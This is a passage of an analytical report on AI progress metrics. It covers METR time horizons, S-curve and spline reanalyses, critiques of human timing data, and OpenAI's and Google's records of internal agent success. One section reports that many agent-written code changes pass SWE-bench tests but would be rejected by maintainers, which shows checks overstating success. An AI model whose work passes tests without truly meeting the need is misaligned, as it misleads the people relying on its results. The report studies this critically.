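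The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact of a change, after GPT-4, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi doubts this but mentions a concern that the record may not correct for the change. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would have hidden some progress.

Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the value of that floor is unknown. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 removes 35% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 56% if it is 0.65. The same measurements could therefore mean different amounts of progress, and we have no better reason to treat loss as the true scale than we have for the Epoch index.

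A comparison of the two measures shows how far they can diverge. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from the same article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
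| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points, or more than four doublings by the rule of thumb, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when loss fell sharply but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break, Techkoll reports. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long written answers, a skill that raises index scores but doesn't affect loss. Measured by loss alone, OpenAI's models barely improved for almost three years and then improved rapidly. On the Epoch index, their progress sped up in late 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models.

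### Programming, screens, video and roads

Rates can differ even within programming. Epoch AI built one index from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best, with no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. A robot that must succeed within a few attempts faces a similar restriction, although WeirdML involves no movement.

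*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) makes the comparison across subjects. METR's researchers took existing benchmarks, found or estimated how long the tasks take people, and calculated time horizons from the models' scores.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | doubles every 2 to 6 months |
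| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Answering questions about videos | videos of about an hour | horizon may not be a suitable measure |
| Tesla's self-driving system | not comparable | about 0.6 doublings a year |

The mathematics result shows that exponential growth is not limited to METR's programming tasks. But competition problems and science questions also have answers that a computer can check immediately, so they extend the trend to other subjects but don't test it on a very different kind of work.

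Using a computer through its screen is closer to the kind of task the embodiment objection is about, because the model must find the right button in an image, click it and notice what changed. Models seem to lag behind their software performance here by a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, screen use would reach the mid-2025 level of software between spring and autumn 2027. This assumes that the two keep improving at the same rate, which a few benchmarks over a short period can't establish.

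The length of a video is a poor measure of how hard a question about it is. A question about the colour of a car may require only one frame of an hour-long film. Answering it correctly is then not an hour's work, and doubling the film's length need not make the question harder.

Driving is the only one of the four that takes place in the physical world, and it has the slowest growth rate, as the slower-rate reading of the embodiment objection predicts. At 0.6 doublings a year, the driving measure doubles every 20 months. In three years it would grow 3.5-fold, while a measure that doubles every four months would grow 512-fold.

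Tesla's software is still only one system from one company. It has to run on a computer inside the car and is not a frontier language model, so the difference in rate could come from hardware or investment instead of the physical setting. The measure is different too, because driving is a continuous activity with no finished product to grade. The natural equivalent of a horizon is how long the car goes before a person has to take over. If takeovers happen at random at a constant rate, half of all stretches last longer than 0.69 times the average interval. This measures reliability, which is not quite the same as the ability to do longer and harder tasks.

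METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. That range is compatible with a common doubling time, because horizons of very different lengths can grow at the same rate. The result for driving, if it holds up, is evidence against a common doubling time.

### When human time predicts little

All these comparisons assume that tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for people. Mertens and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on a broad range of economic tasks, and found that the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed. Their finding is plausible for much ordinary work. Writing 40 routine letters takes all day, but the fortieth is no harder than the first, whereas an early mistake in a day of debugging can spoil the work that follows.

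The finding undermines the doubling time as a measure of progress, because the doubling time depends on how strongly task length affects success as well as on how fast models improve. If a model's log-odds of success rise by g in a year at every task length, its horizon doubles g/b times, where b is again the drop in log-odds for each doubling of task length. An improvement of g = 1 would raise success on a given task from 50% to 73%. With b = 0.6, the horizon would then double 1.7 times a year, or about once every seven months. With b = 0.1, the same improvement would produce ten doublings a year. As b approaches zero, so does the doubling time, and at b = 0 the horizon is undefined.

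A very short doubling time can therefore come from a modest improvement on tasks where length has little effect on the success rate. For such tasks, the success rate is the more informative measure. It can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%, and a steady rise in its log-odds always produces an S-curve.

Moravec's paradox suggests that the time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to whether a robot can do it. Catching a falling cup takes a person under a second, and sorting a thousand cups on a conveyor belt takes all morning, but the catch may be harder for a machine. If human time predicts robots' success as poorly as Mertens and colleagues found it does for AI in other work, a time horizon for physical tasks would not show whether robots lag behind, improve more slowly or face a ceiling.

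## Statistical reanalyses: exponential, S-curve or an artefact of the scale

On METR's software tasks, though not on economic tasks in general, the time a person needs predicts fairly well whether an AI will succeed. But statisticians disagree about the shape of the growth and about what the scale measures. METR argues that growth is exponential because a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons accounts for 98% of their variance. However, a straight line would fit the early part of an S-curve just as well.

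### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues took 15 models that had led the field when they appeared, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. To METR's 50% horizons for these models they fitted the curve

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the midpoint. In the best fit, the midpoint was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

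The two teams measured error differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. METR's regressions use logarithms, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. Suppose a curve misses GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10%, an error of about 14 minutes, whose square is 188. If the curve puts GPT-2's two-second horizon ten times too high, the error is 0.3 minutes, whose square is 0.09. The 10% error on GPT-5 therefore counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold error on GPT-2. In effect, the five models from 2025 determine the curve, which has three adjustable numbers.

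When errors are measured in minutes, the S-curve fits much better, with a typical error of 5 minutes against 18 for METR's line. But METR didn't fit its line to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Logarithms are the better choice here because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with the horizon. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When estimates for the newest models are this uncertain, fitting the data 13 minutes more closely on average is little reason to prefer a curve.

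### One doubling left

A logistic S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so it can double at most once after that. Later measurements can test this prediction.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's August 2025 estimates as 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The June midpoint falls between those releases, so the ceiling is roughly 3.1 to 3.7 hours. METR's new task set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, which complicates the comparison. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 4.8 to 5.7 hours.

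Software ability did not level off at a few hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, more than twice the adjusted ceiling. That estimate alone was not conclusive, because it fell to a little over five hours when METR both dropped the public tasks and allowed for noise in the human times. But by May METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, nearly three times the ceiling, and in November Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid growth after adding much longer tasks.

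### Capability as a product of S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, which is harder to dismiss:

h(d) = γ₁ · B(d) · (1 + γ₂ · R(d))

B is the ability of the base model without reasoning, and R is the contribution of training it to reason, which is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve. The parts multiply because reasoning needs a competent base model and makes that model much more useful. Fitted to METR's data, the base curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026.

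A theorem in the same paper explains why such a product can look exponential. Suppose several technologies follow S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, and overall capability is their product. At first they all grow exponentially, and their growth rates add up. When one levels off, the others keep the product growing. The product levels off only after the last technology has passed its midpoint.

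Suppose three technologies each double every 12 months in their early phase. The product of all three then doubles every four months. When the first technology levels off, the product doubles every six months. When the second levels off, it doubles every 12 months, and when the third does, it stops growing. Someone with noisy data could easily miss the change from four months to six.

In this simplified version, growth can slow down but never speed up, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can accelerate because it adds reasoning as a new factor partway through. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, which supports that part of the model. The theorem is more useful for explaining how exponential growth might end.

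The fitted model also predicts that horizons will stay close to METR's original seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then level off. Its predictions for the months before July were too low, as was METR's trend. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks gives eight or nine hours by the spring of 2026, about half of what METR measured for Mythos. The levelling off has not appeared either. The estimate from November is a doubling every 3.6 months, though it pools models released over a longer period and so could hide a slowdown that began only a few months ago.

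Adding another S-curve could also reconcile the theory with contrary data. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to AI experts to judge whether there will be one. A theory that allows any number of future breakthroughs is compatible with almost any data. The conditional claim that exponential growth may depend on a supply of new methods still stands. Kurzweil held much the same view, but was confident that new methods would keep arriving.

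### Same past, different futures

Ge and colleagues aimed only to show that the data could not exclude a plateau, and a separate analysis supports them. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's January data. The curves predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well and were similar over the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

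More data can rule out a proposed ceiling once models pass it, as they passed the one at a few hours. A ceiling at several months of work would not be detectable in today's measurements. The rate of past growth is therefore much better established than any forecast that extends it.

In April Lee wrote that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR has since added longer tasks, which make an artefact less likely. But, as in January, the change of tasks may itself have altered the slope.

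### A scale with a flat stretch

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline could take almost any shape, provided that longer tasks never became easier. All the AIs share one spline, which converts human time into difficulty for AI.

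The fitted spline is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

A tenfold gain in the horizon therefore requires more improvement at some points than at others, though METR's chart shows every tenfold gain as the same height. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers an AI's log-odds of success by 0.1 inside the flat stretch and by 0.6 above it. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings. To move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, the AI must improve by 0.33 in log-odds, enough to raise its success rate on a given task from 50% to 58%. To move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it must improve by 2.0, enough to raise the rate from 50% to 88%.

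The spline also predicts better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, and the flexible versions scored better on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction has little effect on the latest horizons.

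Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential pattern over time. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, so the pattern appears only in a plot of the finished estimates against release date. They also plotted each AI's underlying ability, the quantity a in METR's formula. After rescaling, it matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability in log-odds than of working time. On that reading, ability rises by a roughly constant amount each year, and "doubling" has no meaning on that scale, as with the Epoch index.

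Nobody knows the shape of the spline beyond 30 hours. A small improvement will lengthen the horizon enormously if the spline has another flat stretch there, but real progress will look like a stall if it is steep. Nguyen and Fithian think this kind of scale could be valuable in robotics, but they warn that human time may not be the best yardstick.

### Is the risk of failure constant per minute?

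In 2025 Ord proposed that AIs fail at longer tasks because they run the same risk of a fatal mistake for each minute that a person would need. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be its half-life. An AI with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure per minute probably declines as a task goes on. A more general curve gives the chance of success as exp(−(t/s)^κ), where t is the length of the task and s sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk per minute is constant, and if κ is below 1, it appears to fall. Fergus Hamilton had found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people.

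The shape matters most for work that has to be reliable. The 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon with κ = 1, and about 1,160 times shorter with κ = 0.6. The doubling time is the same in both cases if κ doesn't change from one model to the next.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the success curve cannot show whether the risk falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk would. In the invented example below, every task has a constant risk. Half the tasks at each length are easy for the AI, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes.

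| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Prediction if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 8% |

The average success rate falls more slowly than a single constant risk of failure predicts, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind of task. An analyst who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the AI becomes less likely to fail as it works.

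METR's tasks seem to vary in difficulty even when they are the same length. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, the figure would be about 60%.

Repeated attempts offer a way around this problem. If each task's risk of failure stays constant as the work goes on, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, whatever the mixture of tasks. In the example, both probabilities are 47%. Zhao therefore asks how much longer a task must be to lower the success rate as much as requiring a second success does. If the task must be twice as long, the risk is constant. If it must be more than twice as long, the risk is falling, and if less, the risk is rising.

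In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling, so there is no evidence that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in the older data, the intervals from runs launched at separate times all lay below one, which suggests that the risk rises. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that experts had timed, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below one.

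The risk could rise because early mistakes compound. Longer tasks may also be disproportionately hard from the start. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include the same task at two lengths. Zhao suggests testing them by having AIs repeatedly attempt shorter and longer portions of the same task.

### Doubts about the tasks and the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin makes a more fundamental criticism of the data that all these analyses share. Witkin argues that the tasks are artificial, that models may have seen many of the answers, and that the data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion.

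On realism, Witkin points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and says this should have been the headline. The reply is that METR found similar rates of improvement on messy and clean tasks, so messiness affects the length of the horizon more than its doubling time. Messiness is still a serious problem for anyone who draws conclusions about jobs from a horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a success rate of only 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks.

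To check for leaked answers, Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in HCAST, METR's main collection, to METR's own ratings. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions, so models might have memorised some answers. METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its newer set as having public statements and solutions. Removing all the public tasks raised or lowered most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. Memorisation may inflate individual scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

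The human times are more open to criticism. Witkin counts 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, or about three per task. METR recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that because only one person per task could win the speed bonus, most had a financial reason to work slowly.

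METR answers that a uniform error in the task times would not change the slope. Witkin replies that the error is unlikely to be uniform. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster, but might finish an "eight-hour" task in a fraction of the time. Correcting for this would compress the top of the scale and lengthen the doubling time.

This is the strongest of Witkin's arguments. METR's own engineers were five to 18 times faster than its contractors, which allows a rough estimate of how much the argument could matter. If specialists were five times faster on eight-hour tasks and no faster on one-minute tasks, with the difference growing steadily in between, the range from one minute to eight hours would shrink from 8.9 doublings to 6.6. A doubling time of seven months would become 9.5 months, and one of 3.6 months would become 4.9. If specialists were 18 times faster on eight-hour tasks,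 the doubling times would be 13 and 6.8 months. In both cases, growth would be slower than METR reports but still exponential.

Another distortion has the opposite effect. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The work itself therefore took less time than was recorded. Correcting for this would lower the time estimates for short tasks and shorten the doubling time.

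Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and predicts that intervals that included their uncertainty would be enormous. In ErnestScribbler's robustness check, where the doubling time changed by less than 10%, including the random uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages the times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The compression that Witkin describes remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

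### The 50% bar and the limits of software

In 2025, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the design and execution of METR's measurement. When the estimate for Mythos caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus set those objections aside and argued that even a carefully made chart would not justify the panic. METR could no longer measure the model's limits at 50% success, but its tasks were still more than hard enough to measure them at 80%, and even more so at 95%.

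The usual reply, that the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, is weaker than it looks. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that both estimates come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. Better results on very long tasks can flatten this curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR's later reanalysis found that predictions were best when every AI's curve had the same slope, which forces the two doubling times to match.

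The level of the 80% horizon is also uncertain. Zhao notes that in Moss's model it changes by about a factor of ten, depending on whether one considers a typical task of a given length or averages over easy and hard ones. Marcus is right that the data don't establish how quickly highly reliable performance is improving.

One participant in the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the trend at a fixed success rate probably underestimates progress towards human-level software work. People fail more often at longer tasks too, so an AI need not succeed 50% or 80% of the time to match them. The participant prefers to compare AI with human success rates at each task length. Marcus's question is different, because someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, even if a person would fail just as often.

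Marcus's other main objection is that the chart covers only software. He doubts, for example, that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR's comparison across subjects partly answers this objection, because METR also found exponential growth on mathematics and science questions. In the comments at Transformer, Witkin replies that those benchmarks share many of the same faults: the human times are often guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for them. Agreement among measures is weaker evidence when they share errors, and nearly all of these measures concern work on a computer.

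Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, more than to larger models. If he is right, progress should be slower wherever a model has no quick way to test its work. The poor results METR found on judgment tasks in November fit this explanation and the one based on reinforcement learning equally well. METR's data do not separate the effect of using tools during a task from the effect of training beforehand.

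## Records of AI agents at work inside companies

METR's horizons and most of the other measures so far come from tasks written to test AI. Witkin quotes METR's own list of what its tasks leave out. In those tasks, the AI never has to deal with another agent, seldom has to economise on a scarce resource and seldom faces consequences for a mistake. Lee adds that tasks in a real workplace are connected to other tasks, that goals change during a project, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

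In 2026 OpenAI and Google began to publish how often AI agents succeed at the jobs their own researchers give them. These records are closer to that workplace, and they help to separate two difficulties that the embodiment objection treats as one, having a body and understanding a situation. If agents do much worse on real requests than on test tasks of the same length, then understanding context is hard for them even when the work isn't physical.

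### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI published its first figures in September 2026, covering January to July. It used an AI classifier to assess whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and it grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

This measurement is looser than METR's because the human times are estimates, whereas METR paid people to do most of its tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also biases the record towards work that is easy to check, and company data were supposed to remove that bias.

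The November update used a revised method and a longer series. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are for agents working on their own, though in the September report more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

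Success rates varied widely by type of work. According to OpenAI, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and evaluate models. For broader categories between August and October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

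Agents scored highest at monitoring training runs, which means watching for trouble and reacting to whatever turns up, and is close to what theorists call situated action. So the scores don't simply fall as the work depends more on context, though many of the monitoring jobs may have consisted of confirming that nothing was wrong. OpenAI's staff also say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, about which an outsider would know almost nothing. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Local knowledge doesn't seem to be a barrier when it is written down where the agent can read it.

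### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

The writer Ramez Naam makes the best-known argument from these records in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The figure for Google comes from a chart that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. It covers a single period, so it gives a level but no growth rate. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that some parts of AI research are being automated but that humans remain involved. Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says this assessment of automation inside Google is new, and complains that the report often gives scores without a way to interpret them.

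Naam converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to 80% horizons at the usual rate of five points per doubling. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the horizon observed there, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of extremely fast progress, overshoots by more than a factor of 100.

Naam argues that the gap between real work and benchmarks is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. That would suggest a slower rate of improvement, not just a lag. The distinction matters because, as Naam anticipates, the usual reply is that exponential growth soon closes such a gap. At 3.6 months per doubling, real work would catch up with today's benchmarks in about a year and a half.

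Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, uses METR's investigation of Anthropic to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Zvi writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (AI developing its own successors) may be less than a year away. But METR's estimate that progress had doubled was for well-specified tasks, while Naam is writing about requests as busy people actually make them, so both could be right about their own kind of work.

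### How much of the gap is real

Much of the 33-fold gap could come from a difference in whose working time is measured. METR uses the hours a newcomer would take, and the maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. Naam accepts that the difference could be as much as tenfold.

If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider, and insiders are ten times faster, then 16 minutes at OpenAI would be two hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. If insiders are 18 times faster, the gap would shrink to less than twofold, and if they are five times faster, to between six- and sevenfold. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take, so nobody outside the company can say how much of this correction to apply.

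The same difference could widen the gap. If insiders' experience helps them more on long tasks than on short ones, as Witkin suspects, the same improvement in AI will add more doublings to a benchmark horizon than to one measured in insiders' time. The widening gap therefore isn't necessarily evidence of a slowdown in ability. Naam can fairly answer that insiders' time is the right measure for predicting when AI will replace insiders.

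The longer figure in the comparison is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from the index. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Mythos Preview, however, is an older model from a different company.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may also explain part of the rise in success. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs, and never improve. If monitoring grows from a fifth of all requests to two fifths, with coding making up the rest, the average success rate still rises from 36% to 47%. OpenAI did see a notable increase in monitoring between January and August.

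But the success rates could also understate the improvement. OpenAI says that researchers were handing over higher-level work as the agents got better, which may have made requests of a given length harder. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish monthly success rates for each kind of work at each length.

### Ambiguous requests

Unlike a benchmark task, a request from a colleague may not come with everything needed to complete it. Naam raises OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 16-minute figure already includes this allowance, so these problems can't also explain the remaining gap.

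It is debatable whether all of these failures should be excused. A failure is not evidence about the agent's ability if nobody could have done what the researcher asked. But if an experienced colleague would have guessed what the researcher meant, or asked one short question, the failure is the kind that critics of the doubling trend have in mind.

Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, built a test for this skill. They took well-specified tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. Then they had agents attempt the incomplete versions to find out which gaps mattered. This gave them 285 tasks. A simulated user could answer questions, but Pu and colleagues treat each question as a burden, since in real work it interrupts somebody.

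Leading models varied widely in how well they recovered from vague requests. Some asked poor questions, some asked too many, and some misread the answers. So at least part of the trouble comes from the agents, and adjusting for all of it would remove something worth measuring. The test does not show how quickly models are improving at this.

### A rough check on the growth rate

OpenAI's four percentages also allow a rough estimate of how fast the 50% horizon is growing. The calculation is this report's own, not OpenAI's or Naam's, and uses the same log-odds scale as METR's curve.

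The rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks adds 1.05 to the log-odds of success, and the rise from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks adds 1.28. Dividing these gains by b, the amount by which the log-odds fall when a task becomes twice as long, gives the number of times the horizon doubled. The two groups are one doubling apart in task length, so b is the difference between their log-odds, which was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The table shows the results if b stays constant over the seven months, including for the value of 0.6 used in the earlier worked example.

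| Assumed b | Doubling time from 2–4 hour tasks | Doubling time from 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.60 | 4.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 0.69 | 4.6 months | 3.8 months |

The range of 2.5 to 4.6 months includes METR's figure of 3.6 months, so on this measure, ability at real research work has been growing about as fast as ability on benchmarks. The calculation accepts OpenAI's success rates as reported. If a change in the mix of requests produced half of the gain in log-odds, each doubling time in the range would be twice as long.

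The apparent contradiction with Naam arises because the slope, b, changed. In March, each doubling of task length halved the odds of success. By October, it reduced them by only 37%, so the curve was flatter. If each month keeps its own slope, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to two hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate would take 19 months to double.

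The 50% horizon can therefore grow fast while the 80% horizon stays low and grows slowly. The 16 minutes calculated here matches Naam's figure partly by luck, because Naam adjusted the success rates first, and this calculation extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Records of short tasks are a much better guide to the 80% horizon.

A curve like October's could appear if some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with their length. An agent may lack a permission, misunderstand what the researcher wants or break a convention that nobody wrote down. Suppose 15% of requests at every length fail for such reasons. The agent must then complete 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. If the share is 20%, the agent can't exceed 80% even on the shortest tasks, so its 80% horizon would stay close to zero even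 if it became able to do week-long projects.

If this is what happened, steady doubling and the difficulty of context are both real but affect different parts of the curve. Better models would complete longer and longer jobs, while a persistent share of failures would limit the reliability of short ones. OpenAI's data don't establish this as the cause, since a change in the mix of requests could also flatten the curve.

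### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

METR found a related gap in open-source software, where outsiders can inspect the work. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines a popular benchmark built from real problems in public software projects. A problem counts as solved if the agent's code change passes the project's automatic tests. METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review such changes as they would any contribution.

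The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, which it estimated by showing them human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the program or did not properly fix the problem. Others worked but did not meet the project's coding standards.

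The agents were from 2024 and 2025, so the figure of one half is probably out of date. They also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as human contributors usually do, so the same agents might have exceeded half with feedback. Still, the study shows how an automatic test can overstate success even when the test has no errors. Maintainers also consider how a change fits with the rest of the code and who will have to maintain it, and an automatic test covers very little of this.

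### Capability and useful application

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three processes that move at different speeds: advances in AI methods and capabilities, the development of useful applications, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. They compare AI to electric motors. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity.

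On this view, METR's doubling time could be correct and still be a poor forecast of what AI does in the world. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* makes a narrower version of this point. In a 2025 test by OpenAI, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed four-to-seven-hour tasks from their own industries. Other experts then compared human and AI work without knowing which was which, and the humans won only narrowly. But a professor's job includes teaching, research, administration and looking after students, so an AI that can do one of these tasks changes the job without replacing it.

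Supporters of short timelines respond by citing trend lines. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic called Mouthy Infidel, who points out that METR's horizon, the Epoch index and other measures all show rapid exponential growth. Hanania, who sees AI as a normal technology, replies with Naam's chart. The critic's argument doesn't really address Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, because those measures all track capability.

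OpenAI's usage records provide a better reply. Between May and October, agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 working days per calendar day, doubling about every six weeks. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents for three months. At OpenAI, at least, adoption did not take decades, and it happened while agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

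OpenAI is an unusual employer because it builds the agents, its staff can program, and its median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at list prices. Its researchers still chose nearly all the main ideas behind its recent models. They think they are better than the agents at judging which ideas are worth trying, which is consistent with the poor results on METR's judgment tasks.

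A success rate of 46% is also much more useful in some kinds of work than in others. When an agent's code fails, a researcher can often throw it away and try again, and most of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once. This works as long as failures do little harm and are easy to notice. A robot that drops half the plates it picks up can't undo the damage by trying again. In work like that, the 80% horizon, or a stricter one, matters more than the 50% horizon. In OpenAI's records, the 80% horizon is the one that has grown slowly.

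## Philosophical arguments from the body and the situation

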